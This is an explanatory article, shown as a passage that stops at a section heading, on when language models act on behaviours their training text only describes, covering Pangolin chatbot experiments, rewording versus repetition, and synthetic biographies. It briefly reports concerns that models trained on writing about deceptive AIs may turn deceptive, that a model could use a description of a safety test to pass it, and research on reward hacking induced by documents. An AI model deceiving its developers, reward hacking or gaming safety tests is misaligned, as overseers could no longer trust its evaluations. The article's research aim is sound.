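# When language models act on what their training data only describes: the data conditions

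## What does it mean for a model to act on something it has only read?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, including research papers, news stories, company documents and science fiction about AI systems. A sentence in that writing may state how an AI behaves without giving an example of the behavior. A model trained on that sentence will sometimes behave that way itself, but often it can only repeat the sentence when asked. Since 2023, researchers have studied what determines which of these happens, first with invented chatbots and more recently with documents that AI companies write about their own products. The composition of the training text explains much of the difference.

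### How a language model comes by its behavior

The pieces are tokens, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes as short chunks of text, often only a few characters long. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training uses texts that already exist. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that fix its computation, so that the tokens which in fact came next get a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training lowers the quantity

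L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the term after the logarithm is the probability that the network gave to token number t on the basis of the tokens before it. The prediction runs one way only, from what precedes to what follows, and this has consequences for the order in which a text should state a fact. To write something new, the program draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

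Developers apply this procedure in stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting this text well takes more than grammar. For example, a network needs the method of multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and it needs some model of what two rival colleagues each want to continue a story about them. Pretraining produces a base model, which has no fixed role and continues whatever text it receives. It continues a recipe with more of the recipe, and it may follow a question with another question.

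An assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT is the same kind of network after further training. Even a base model will act as a crude assistant if the prompt, the text it receives as input, is a dialogue that stops where the assistant's next line should begin. Marks and colleagues mention an early version that placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Post-training builds the assistant role into the model's parameters. Developers train the model on dialogues with good replies and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Finetuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller body of text. It covers parts of post-training and most of the laboratory experiments on what models learn from descriptions.

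Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. The word has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it broadly as any intermediate phase, typically on more specialized data than pretraining, with less text than pretraining and more than the stage after it. Research on the behavior of AI systems uses the word more narrowly. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines "alignment midtraining" as further training of a base model on documents that resemble pretraining text, contain no dialogue between user and assistant, and carry facts, rules or motivations that are meant to influence what the model does later. At this stage, the model has not yet been trained to act as the assistant it is learning about.

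### Descriptions and demonstrations

The standard example comes from *Taken out of context*, in which Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots, gave each one a habit, and finetuned base models on text about them. One chatbot, Pangolin, is made by a fictitious company called Latent AI and answers in German.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German." This sentence is a description, which is text that states how an AI behaves, or should behave, without showing it do so. A demonstration would be an English question to Pangolin, such as "What's the weather like today?", followed by a reply in German. Declarative knowledge is what a model learns from statements. Berglund and colleagues contrast it with procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to do the thing.

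Training treats both kinds of text the same way, raising the probability of each token given the ones before it. Training on the demonstration makes German words more likely after a question to Pangolin, which is the behavior itself. Training on the description makes the word "German" more likely after "The Pangolin chatbot answers in", but the formula for L contains no term that links this to a question about the weather. If the description still changes the reply, the model has generalized from a statement to behavior. It could just as well have lowered L by storing the sentence and changing nothing else.

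A document meant only to describe a behavior can easily demonstrate it by accident. A short story in which Pangolin greets a customer with "Guten Tag" looks like an ordinary document, but it demonstrates the behavior. Baines and colleagues generated a large set of documents about an AI that follows a charter and found many explicit demonstrations among them. They had to replace some with purely qualitative descriptions before they could measure the effect of description alone. Hu, Wright and colleagues avoided demonstrations from the start in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by violating its intent, and their documents discuss Claude's supposed tendency to do this, or never to do it, without giving any examples.

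### Recall and acting

One way to test a model trained on the Pangolin sentence is to ask which language Pangolin uses. A model that answers "German" has recalled the description. Another is to ask Pangolin the weather question in English, without mentioning languages. If the model answers in German, it is acting on the description. If it answers in English, it is not, even if it passed the first test.

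The recall question is about Pangolin and its language, so the training sentence nearly answers it, while the weather question shares only a name with that sentence. Berglund and colleagues therefore scored recall and acting separately. For recall, they looked for the right keywords in replies to 50 prompts that the model had not seen in training. For acting, they checked whether each reply carried out the chatbot's task. Recall was easier, and small models in particular could describe the task without carrying it out.

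Baines and colleagues report on a much newer model that was trained on documents about a charter for dispatching trading ships, and then trained with reinforcement learning on dispatch decisions. In its written reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down its options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in those documents, but then chose the most profitable option anyway. A developer who only asked the model about its charter would have learned little about its choices.

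### Three routes to the same German reply

Acting on a description is also easy to confuse with two more ordinary things that language models do. Berglund and colleagues set the three cases side by side, with the same output in each. With Pangolin's name in the prompt, the comparison looks like this:

| | Instruction in the prompt | Exchange memorized | Only the description in training |
|---|---|---|---|
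| **Training text about Pangolin** | None | The weather question to Pangolin, with a German reply | "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", and no reply by Pangolin |
| **Prompt** | The weather question, plus an instruction to answer as Pangolin, in German | The weather question, worded exactly as in training | The weather question to Pangolin, with no mention of German |
| **Source of the German reply** | The model follows the instruction in front of it | The model reproduces a stored continuation | The model connects the name with the description and applies it |
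| **What would remove the German** | Deleting the instruction | Asking a different question | Deleting the description from the training text |

An observer cannot tell from the reply alone which case produced it, so the experiments need controls. Berglund and colleagues put 100 test questions to each chatbot, so remembering one answer by luck cannot explain the results. They checked by hand that no text about the tested chatbots contained an example of the task, and they compared the results with those of the same model before finetuning. For one experiment they also trained a second model on the same data with every description of Pangolin removed, which is the test in the last cell of the table.

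One acknowledged limitation is that the largest model in the study, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, had already learned German in pretraining. The description only had to get the model to use that ability under a new name. The Pangolin experiment therefore doesn't test the harder question of whether a description can produce behavior that appears nowhere in pretraining.

### Out-of-context reasoning

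When a model acts on something its training data only described, it is reasoning out of context. It uses information from training that is not in the prompt, and it does so without writing out the steps. In in-context reasoning, by contrast, the information or the steps are in the text in front of the model. Berglund and colleagues define out-of-context reasoning using a prompt x and a training document d that are related in a way that takes real understanding to see. A model M reasons out of context if d influences its output M(x), assuming M would have answered differently without d or another document with the same information. They leave "real understanding" as an intuition.

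Evans (2026), who worked on the Pangolin study, gives an example without chatbots in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*. A user asks the model which writer received the literature Nobel in Taylor Swift's birth year. If the model answers "Camilo José Cela" at once, and has not memorized the answer, it must have combined two facts, her birth in 1989 and that year's prize, inside the computation that yields the next token. If it first writes "Taylor Swift was born in 1989", it has written out the intermediate step and can reason from it in context. Evans concedes that one often cannot be certain whether a model reasoned or memorized, and picks examples where memorization seems very unlikely.

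The Pangolin test also has a two-step version, in which the prompt asks how Latent AI's assistant would reply but doesn't name Pangolin, so the model has to connect the company with the chatbot and the chatbot with German. Researchers call this a two-hop test, and they call a test that names the chatbot a one-hop test.

The strict definition rules out written steps because a model that reasons in writing can first recall the description and then follow it. Once it writes "Pangolin answers in German", the description is in its context and works like any other instruction. Hu and colleagues let their models write in a scratchpad before acting, but still call this out-of-context reasoning because the prompt did not refer to the facts in the training documents. This looser definition is closer to how people use current assistants, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Using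 both definitions makes results harder to compare, since a model may fail the strict test and pass the looser one.

Marks and colleagues use the idea of characters to explain why a description can affect a model's behavior even when the training procedure does not require it. A base model learns to predict what many people and fictional characters would say next, and facts about a character improve those predictions. After a paragraph about a shy Norwegian sailor, for example, a good predictor gives more probability to short replies and mentions of boats. On this view, a sentence about Pangolin is evidence about a character, and the model uses it when continuing that character's lines. This explains the successes better than the failures, in which a model can reproduce the evidence on request but still continues the lines as if it lacked it.

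### Why developers care

Some of the leading AI companies write long documents on how their models should behave. According to Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) in *Model Spec Midtraining*, developers usually instill such a document by finetuning on demonstrations that conform to it. No set of demonstrations can cover every situation a model will meet, so developers have begun to train on text about the document too. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic writes that it aims to stabilize Claude's character "via training on documents like this one". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports that synthetic document finetuning, or further training on many machine-written documents, improved the conduct of Claude models in ethical tests. It names as a key risk that a model might recite the constitution perfectly without responding in accordance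 with it. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) describes a case of recitation, in which a user, Richard Weiss, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce at length a document about its values that was in its training but not in its prompt. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by contrast with Anthropic's ethical test results, the effects of training on stories about well-behaved AIs largely faded in realistic tests.

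Descriptions can also end up in training data unintentionally. The web contains a lot of writing about AIs that deceive their makers, and OpenAI's researchers raise the possibility that models trained on it will become deceptive too. Berglund and colleagues worried that a model might read about a safety test in its training data and use that information to pass the test on the first attempt. Developers with either concern need to know when a description will change a model's behavior, as do developers who write constitutions.

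Experiments have tied the outcome to five conditions:

- **Wording:** whether the training text repeats one sentence about Pangolin or states the same fact in many different ways.
- **Order:** whether the text puts the situation before the response, as a prompt will, or the other way round.
- **Examples:** whether some of the text demonstrates the behavior, or a related one, alongside the descriptions.
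- **Size:** how large the model is, and whether a larger one can do with less help from the data.
- **Self-reference:** whether the model connects the AI in the description with the one whose replies it is producing.

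## Does repeating one statement change behavior, and does rewording it?

The simplest way to teach a model about a chatbot is to train it repeatedly on one sentence describing the chatbot. When Berglund and colleagues tried this, it had almost no effect on the models' behavior. When they replaced the copies with hundreds of rewordings, their largest model began to act like some of the chatbots. Their comparison is still the most direct evidence on wording, but it used old base models, GPT-3 (released in 2020) and LLaMA-1 (released in early 2023).

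### One sentence, three hundred copies

Each of the seven invented chatbots has one task. Pangolin answers in German and Albatross answers questions incorrectly. Raccoon replies to an adjective with its antonym, and Aardvark replies to a country's name with its international calling code. Kakapo picks out the name in a message, Narwhal labels a text as positive or negative, and Quokka answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest".

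In Experiment 1a, the training set contained 300 copies of each chatbot's sentence, each a separate document. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters was trained on the set for up to five passes, so each sentence appeared up to 1,500 times during training. Each test prompt named a chatbot, gave a question and ended where the reply should begin. Replies were scored as right or wrong, and the overall score was the average accuracy across the seven chatbots.

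The trained model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before training. A gap that small could come from a single chatbot, and Berglund and colleagues attribute it to noise in the automatic grading of one task. That task is probably Albatross's, because the researchers had to ask ChatGPT whether each answer was factually wrong, whereas a program could grade most of the other tasks by looking for the right word or number.

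More training on the same data did not help either, since one pass gave a better score than five. Missing knowledge also can't explain the result. A model might learn that it should give Zimbabwe's calling code and still fail because it hasn't learned the code, but Quokka's task requires only a phrase that appears in the training sentence.

### Three hundred rewordings

For Experiment 1b, Berglund and colleagues kept 300 documents per chatbot but made them all different, a method called paraphrase augmentation. They wrote five versions of each description by hand, then showed ChatGPT a random sample of these and asked for 30 more in varied phrasing and styles. A program removed any sentence that lacked a required word, such as "German" for Pangolin, and they repeated this process until they had 300. One result was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Some rewordings added irrelevant detail.

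After one pass through this material, GPT-3 scored 17%. The number of documents was the same as before, so the improvement did not come from more text.

A further experiment kept the training set the same size and varied the share of documents that were rewordings instead of exact copies. With no rewordings, accuracy was about 0%. With 10% rewordings, or about 30 of a chatbot's 300 documents, accuracy was already significantly above the untrained model's 2%.

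Berglund and colleagues also tried another kind of help, which they call auxiliary demonstrations. They added three more chatbots to the training set, with 50 demonstrations for each as well as its descriptions. One of them, Oryx, speaks French. In its demonstrations, a user asks how it is, Oryx notes in a line of thought that it must respond in French, and it then replies "Bien". These demonstrations contain no information about Pangolin. The researchers hoped the model would learn from Oryx that a chatbot's description predicts its replies, and would apply this to the seven chatbots for which it had seen only descriptions.

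Adding the demonstrations to rewordings roughly doubled the score, to 37%. Without rewordings, the demonstrations left accuracy at the level of the untrained model. A likely reason is that a model can learn to predict Oryx's French replies from the 50 demonstrations alone, without connecting them to the separate documents that describe Oryx. Only that connection would help with Pangolin. Berglund and colleagues left for later work the question of why rewording would make the connection easier.

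The average conceals very uneven results. With rewordings and auxiliary demonstrations together, GPT-3 scored as follows on the individual tasks:

| Chatbot | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Reply with a fixed phrase | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give the antonym | 70% |
| Aardvark | Give the calling code | 60% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name | 10% |
| Narwhal | Label the sentiment | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% |
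| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% |

Quokka has the best result, and its task is the closest to recall because it only requires repeating words from Quokka's own description. Narwhal's 10% is worse than it looks, because a model that had learned only to answer "positive" or "negative" would get many answers right by guessing. Pangolin, the usual example for explaining this research, failed completely here.

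That failure depended partly on the prompt. In the harder two-hop test, the model replied in German to most questions when the prompt was worded differently. In the one-hop test, GPT-3's average accuracy ranged from 19% to 42% across five prompt formats. It scored highest with the format used in the training demonstrations, which also prompts the model to write out its reasoning before it replies. When the researchers added a worked example of another chatbot following its description before the question in two of the formats, as a hint, accuracy fell to 8% and 5%.

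### "Necessary and sufficient"

Berglund and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing is "necessary and sufficient for out-of-context reasoning in our setup". The last three words matter.

Rewording the description produced an effect that chance cannot explain, but it did not make the behavior reliable. The model did what the description called for 17% of the time, and even with demonstrations it failed more often than it succeeded. The same models did consistently better when the prompt included the task description, so much of the shortfall came from having to use what they had learned in training.

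The effect persisted under some changes to the setup. When Berglund and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training set, accuracy dropped only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the data. They also saw a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment across model sizes with ten other tasks. However, these were all familiar tasks, as answering in German was.

The claim that rewording is "necessary" rests on the mixing experiment, which compared rewordings only with exact copies. The experiment showed that exact copies were not enough for GPT-3, but it did not test whether some other kind of variety would have worked as well. The claim also applies only to acting on descriptions, because in another experiment from the same study a model learned a good deal from descriptions without any rewording.

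That experiment, Experiment 2, tested whether a model can learn which sources to trust. The training set described 60 chatbots, and two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of each one. For 40 of the chatbots, the set also included an unattributed description that matched one of the two accounts. If TechNews was fully reliable, this description always matched the TechNews account. The model then had to state the tasks of the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the conflicting accounts.

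GPT-3 sided with TechNews 98% of the time when that outlet was always right, 100% when it was right in nine cases out of ten, and 92% when it was right in three out of four. When the two outlets were equally reliable, it chose TechNews 60% of the time. So the model had learned a fairly subtle pattern and applied it to chatbots for which it hadn't been given the answer. But it only had to produce a description, the same sort of text it had trained on. Berglund and colleagues also ran early trials in which the model had to act on the more reliable description, and report that these were inconclusive.

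Even recall can depend on wording more than this success suggests. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained small models on made-up capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". A 410-million-parameter model then completed that sentence correctly for 99.5% of the facts. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", it got none right. The score was still zero in every run after four times as much training.

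A second model first saw a different set of facts in five forms, including questions and commands, then the same plain statements about the new capitals. It answered the list entry correctly for 97.7% of them, although neither stage of its training had included list entries. Varied practice with currencies worked nearly as well as varied practice with capitals, and even practice with wrong capitals helped a great deal.

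The kind of variety mattered, though. A 5% dose of other forms brought the score on list entries to 38.1%, while the same dose of paraphrases that were still plain statements gave 0.3%. Jang and colleagues tested only the recall of simple facts, in models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, but their results suggest that "rewording" is too broad a term. Training on a thousand declarative sentences about Pangolin may prepare a model for another declarative sentence about it, but help much less with a prompt in a different form.

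### Single statements on newer models

The most recent evidence suggests that newer models have trouble with repeated sentences, as GPT-3 did. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tried two ways of building a specific statement into the parameters of current open models. One was to train repeatedly on the statement's exact words.

Recall is the easier of the two tests, but the models did poorly at it when Saka trained them on text stating the facts. They recalled 30% of the facts in a chat, compared with 80% when the facts were in the prompt. Saka concludes that this training stores the format of the text rather than the fact.

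The other method trained the model on the behavior. The model first judged a batch of new triples of whole numbers with a rule about them in its prompt, and was then trained to give the same judgments without the rule. Over 100 trials, two models of different design scored 0.83 and 0.88 after this training, compared with 0.84 and 0.88 with the rule in the prompt. These scores are not directly comparable with the recall figures, because they concern a rule rather than facts. Saka also compared repetition with examples, not with rewording. The training on text changed only a small part of each network, so it does not fully replicate Berglund and colleagues' experiment.

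Repetition can also do harm. The training that stored the facts lowered the models' scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 36 to 38 points, while the training on judgments did not change them.

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted one odd text at a time into the training of several models, typically in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. One of these texts ends by linking the feeling of joy with the color vermilion. As a side effect, a model trained on it would give vermilion as the color of polluted water, sand and human skin.

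To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared the probability of the keyword before and after training, over a set of prompts T on the same theme that had nothing to do with the text:

S = average over T of [ P_after(keyword | T) / P_before(keyword | T) ].

A value of 1 means no change. The spillover was greatest for keywords to which the model had assigned a probability below about one in a thousand in their context, and this pattern was already visible after three presentations of a text. Repeating a single statement can therefore quickly change what a model writes, but the change is that a word appears in answers where it doesn't belong. If Pangolin's description had the same effect, the model would mention German whenever someone asked about languages, but still answer questions about the weather in English. Changed outputs are evidence that a model is acting on a description only if this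 kind of spillover has been ruled out.

### What later work does with the recipe

Since 2023, researchers have mostly assumed that variety is necessary and built it into their methods. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) did this in *Programming by Backprop*, and addressed the problem of familiar tasks by inventing small computer functions with meaningless names. One of them, Blaankle, doubles a number and removes any minus sign, so an input of −3 gives 6. No model could have learned this rule beforehand, and every model scored zero before training.

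Models trained on the code of such functions, without examples of their use, got scores that Cook and colleagues describe as negligible to low. The open model Qwen3-14B reached 37% after it was first trained on both code and worked examples for other functions. This applies the idea behind the auxiliary demonstrations to tasks that were new to the model.

Varied wording was essential here too, but Cook and colleagues varied the request that introduced the code and left the code itself unchanged. They used 20 templates, such as "Write a Python function that solves the following problem". In a separate test, they put all the training data into one stage and repeated each piece of code more times, with varied text around it. Performance rose until it approached that of the two-stage method. Repeating the code exactly was evidently no obstacle, provided that the text around it varied and other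 functions came with examples.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, followed the original method more closely, using GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They kept Pangolin and Albatross and added Axolotl, a chatbot that prefers words beginning with a vowel. For each chatbot, they wrote five questions and answers about its behavior and expanded them to 300. As in 2023, they checked the results by hand to exclude demonstrations of the behavior.

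Their first test ran in the opposite direction from Berglund and colleagues'. The model saw a conversation in which its own earlier replies showed one of the behaviors, and then had to give its name. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no earlier replies, and at least 84% of the time after one or more replies in German. It showed no such increase for the other two chatbots, and a series of vowel-heavy replies made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed with all three chatbots.

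A second test came closer to measuring whether the model acts on the descriptions. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies that never mentioned Axolotl, raising the share of words that begin with a vowel as the rounds went on. A version first trained on the descriptions reached an average of 50% such words after four rounds, while a version without them needed all seven. The two separated clearly only from the fourth round on, so the descriptions seem to have made the behavior easier to train rather than producing it directly. GPT-4o mini again showed no difference.

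This study is weak evidence about rewording because it had no condition with exact copies. The 300 generated texts were all of similar length, and the models trained on them began to give shorter replies of similar length in general. So paraphrases that differ in every phrase can still teach a pattern that nobody intended.

Rewording also does not beat repetition under all training conditions. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two with equal amounts of text, using 36 recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They tested recall and simple inference, not behavior. With small batches, where the model updates its parameters after relatively few texts, repeating a document helped for about 20 exposures, and then performance fell sharply. Cycling through the document and nine paraphrases kept the model improving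 for about 40 exposures. With larger batches, which mixed in more unrelated text, repetition did less damage and the advantage of paraphrasing shrank or disappeared.

Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 in batches of only eight documents and showed it each repeated sentence at least 300 times. Some of the contrast they found may therefore come from overfitting, in which a model fits its training text so closely that it does worse on other text. Real pretraining uses far larger batches. Lee and colleagues resumed the original pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model with batches of 1,024, and its accuracy on inference questions was about 42% with either repetition or paraphrases. Accuracy rose to 49% when they added texts that explained the same material in another form, as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a page of questions and answers.

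## Why does rewording help when repetition does not?

A model that has trained on one sentence hundreds of times can usually recite it, so repetition leaves something in the parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, argue that repetition lets the model connect a fact to the whole run of words that came before it in training, while varied text pushes the model to connect the fact to the name of the person or thing concerned. A later question often shares only that name with the original text. Their experiments test recall, not behavior, but they suggest an answer to the question that Berglund and colleagues left open about their chatbots.

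### One hundred thousand biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to know exactly what was in their models' training data, so they invented 100,000 people and trained models from scratch on biographies of them. A program gave each person a unique name and chose a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. The sixth fact, the city where the person worked, was the location of the employer's headquarters. Each biography had six sentences, one per fact, and the program picked a template for each sentence from about 50 options. The standard model had 124 million parameters, the same size as the smallest GPT-2.

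Allen-Zhu and Li then finetuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it with the same six questions about the other half and counted only exact matches as correct. The model had been trained on these people's biographies but not on any questions about them, so it could not have memorized the answers.

With a single biography per person, the model got 9.7% right. It had memorized the biographies, since it predicted the tokens stating the facts with well over 99% accuracy, and it had learned the finetuning answers almost perfectly. More of the same did not help. A network with 682 million parameters failed too, although it had seen each person's biography about 1,350 times. Varying the text made a large difference:

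| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Training length was the same in every row, so a model with five biographies per person was trained on each biography about a fifth as often. The gain therefore did not come from repeating the facts more times.

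### What comes before "Princeton"

In the standard order, Anya Briar Forger's biography gives her date of birth, October 2, 1996, and then continues, "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." At the word "Princeton", training lowers the quantity

− log p(Princeton | Anya Briar Forger, October 2, 1996, "She spent her early years in").

The model can predict the city from anything to the right of the bar that singles out Anya. Her name does, but so do the date and the phrase together. With 67,200 possible dates and 49 templates for the birth city, the chance that anyone else among the 100,000 people shares both is only about 3%. The training loss does not favor the name. If the model ties Princeton to the full combination, it predicts the biography perfectly, but a question that supplies only her name will not retrieve the city.

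Rewording removes some of these cues. With five wordings in the standard order, the phrase before "Princeton" changes, but the date still comes before the city every time. With five different orders, the date sometimes comes after the city, so the model cannot rely on the date. The name is then the only thing specific to Anya that always comes before the city, because each biography begins with it.

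A single shuffle made things worse. It still left each biography as one fixed text, so the same words always came before each fact. It also removed a small advantage of the standard order, in which the birth date came straight after the name. With that order, the model had answered 33% of the questions about birth dates, far more than for most other facts. It helps when the same person's facts appear in different surroundings, but making one person's text look different from another's isn't enough.

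The same reasoning fits Pangolin, though Allen-Zhu and Li did not study chatbots. In 300 copies of "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", "German" always follows "answers in", and other chatbots' descriptions need not contain that phrase. A model can lower its loss by relying on the phrase to predict "German". A conversation about the weather contains the name but not the phrase. The rewording "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" also lacks the phrase, but it still mentions the chatbot and its language together.

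### What the probes found

This account makes a prediction about the inside of the network, which Allen-Zhu and Li tested with linear probes. At each position in a text, a network computes a list of numbers, h, from which it predicts the next token. A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read a fact from those numbers:

p(fact | h) = softmax(Wh + b).

Each candidate, such as each possible birth city, gets a score that is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. The network itself stays fixed except for a small adjustment to its input layer. The probe can do little more than add, so if it succeeds, the fact was already in h in a simple form.

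Allen-Zhu and Li first probed the model just before the first fact in each biography, when it had read little more than the name. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the first token of the birth city for only 5.9% of people, compared with 2.5% for guessing. One sentence later, after the birth date and just before the city, the probe was right 100% of the time. With five shuffled wordings of each biography, it was already right 100% of the time at the first position.

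Replacing "she" with the person's full name in every sentence also helped. In otherwise unchanged single biographies, this raised how often the probes could read the birth city early from 5.9% to 52.1%, and the model became better at answering questions. One likely reason is that the name is now next to each fact, so the model can use it instead of the other cues.

More variety of one kind does not always move a particular fact closer to the name. When the order stayed fixed, the probe could read the birth city early for 70.7% of people with two wordings per person, but for only 44.6% with five.

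In another test, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model only a person's name and probed its last layer. Across the training sets, the probe's success closely tracked how well the finetuned model answered questions. This is good evidence that the fact has to be available from the name, but some of the agreement is to be expected. Finetuning and probing both make small changes to a trained model to get a fact from a name, so when one fails, the other is likely to fail too. The probe also doesn't show that the model itself uses the information the probe can read.

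An experiment that changed the data supports this account more directly. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote biographies in which the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major and the employer before the work city, but shuffled the order of the pairs. The probe then read the second fact of a pair much better at positions where the first had already appeared. As the account predicts, the model had learned to get Anya's birth city partly from her birth date. Giving each person two or five such biographies reduced this dependence but did not remove it.

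Misleading cues can come from neighboring words as well as from the order of sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a network to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. It learned birth dates and majors well but did poorly on most other facts. They explain that the two parts of "Bellevue, WA" predict each other so well that connecting either with the person would have done little to improve the network's predictions.

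Finetuning can itself make a model fail to give a fact it has stored. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports that finetuning a model on little-known facts, which it has stored poorly, makes its answers less accurate than finetuning it on well-known ones. The paper includes a proof that such training can lead a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has the fact. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, unless a probe also fails to find it.

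### Help from other people's biographies

A developer might not be able to reword every fact, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether rewording some facts helps a model recall others. To the original people, who had one shuffled biography each, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. They finetuned the model only on questions about the celebrities, then tested it on questions about the original people. Adding the celebrities raised accuracy from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the original people's biographies had not changed. When a language model wrote the biographies in a more natural style, adding celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%.

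Probing showed that the ordinary people's facts had also become readable from their names. Both groups' facts pass through the same parameters, so the model can apparently use the storage method required by the varied biographies for the ordinary people too. Mixing in Wikipedia and books, however, improved the model's English, but it still had trouble answering questions about the biographies. The celebrities' biographies also helped less when their format differed from the others, for example when only one group's sentences were shuffled.

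Accuracy also improved without any change to the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a new model on the single biography of each person together with the questions about half of the people, instead of saving the questions for finetuning. The model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, compared with 9.7% when the questions came later. With the more natural biographies, the figure was 77.7%.

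In a question, only the name indicates whose fact to give. Allen-Zhu and Li tracked the model's accuracy during training and found that it first learned facts from the questions and only then connected them with the biographies. They compare this to studying to pass a test. Once the model had stored facts about half of the people in a form that a name could retrieve, it stored facts about the other half in a similar way. However, questions made up 80% of the training text, and the model did worse with a smaller share, especially when the biographies had little variety.

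These results help explain why examples from chatbots such as Oryx helped only alongside reworded descriptions. Like the celebrities, Oryx gave the model practice with a related case. But if repetition left "answers in German" tied to a phrase, the model would not recall it from Pangolin's name, so practice at using what it recalls from a name would be of little use.

### Variety without extra repetition

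Allen-Zhu and Li compared a handful of data sets, while Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, varied diversity in small steps and kept the number of times each fact appeared roughly constant. They used an artificial language with no real words, in which a fact is a pair of tokens, a source and a target, that a program inserts into a sequence of random filler. Ten templates differ in the statistics of the filler, in where the pair goes, or in both. At the lowest diversity setting, each fact appears in only one template, and at the highest it appears in nine. They tested whether a small network could complete a fact in a template where it had never seen that fact.

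All the networks eventually learned the facts perfectly in the familiar templates. When each fact had appeared in only one or two templates, most networks did badly in new ones, and further training did not fix this. Networks that saw each fact in many templates learned more slowly at first. After about 3,000 training steps, an intermediate number of templates gave the best results, but by 16,000 steps the networks trained on many templates had caught up. The best amount of rewording therefore depends on how long training lasts.

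Low diversity delayed learning only slightly, with no lasting failure, in the one case where the pair occupied the same two positions in every template. The network could find the fact by its position, which suggests that variety matters less when the format already marks which items belong together.

Behnia and colleagues also found that, at every level of diversity, some parameter settings minimize the training loss and also work in new templates. The networks therefore have enough capacity to generalize, but training on low-diversity data does not reach those settings. When the researchers froze the input and output layers from a network trained on varied data, the remaining layers could learn facts that generalized, even from data with little variety. But when they continued to train all the layers of a well-trained network on low-diversity data, its performance fell. A developer who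 rewords carefully at first and later repeats one fixed text might undo some of the benefit, although these networks were very small, with only 32 numbers per token.

Variety is harder to separate from repetition in larger models. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) trained models such as Llama 3.1 8B on text about invented events, mixed with 19 times as much ordinary web text. One training set contained fact sheets listing people, places and details. Others contained documents based on those sheets, such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. The models memorized the fact sheets fastest, but training on them improved answers to multiple-choice questions the least.

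The fact sheets did not teach facts best, even though they state them most plainly. But the comparison is uneven because there were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the models saw each sheet more often. The models trained on documents also improved on questions about events missing from their training text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could not determine how much of the gain came from learning individual facts and how much from picking up the fiction's general style and content.

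A mathematical result for much simpler networks explains the benefit of rewording by its effect on later finetuning. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, and assumes that pretraining expresses it through K different relation templates. Finetuning then teaches the model to answer questions using N of the facts. This finetuning has to cover enough of the templates through which pretraining stored the facts, but it doesn't have to cover every fact.

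Finetuning on N facts, each with K templates, covers at most N × K templates. If there are 1,000 templates and each fact appears in one, 100 questions cover at most 100 templates. With five templates per fact, they can cover 500. The proof shows that errors become exponentially small once finetuning covers enough templates, whereas with too little coverage a model may be unable to produce a fact it has stored. On this view, rewording helps because it lets finetuning reach each fact through more templates, which is compatible with the idea that rewording also moves facts onto names.

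### Facts that a model can recall but not use

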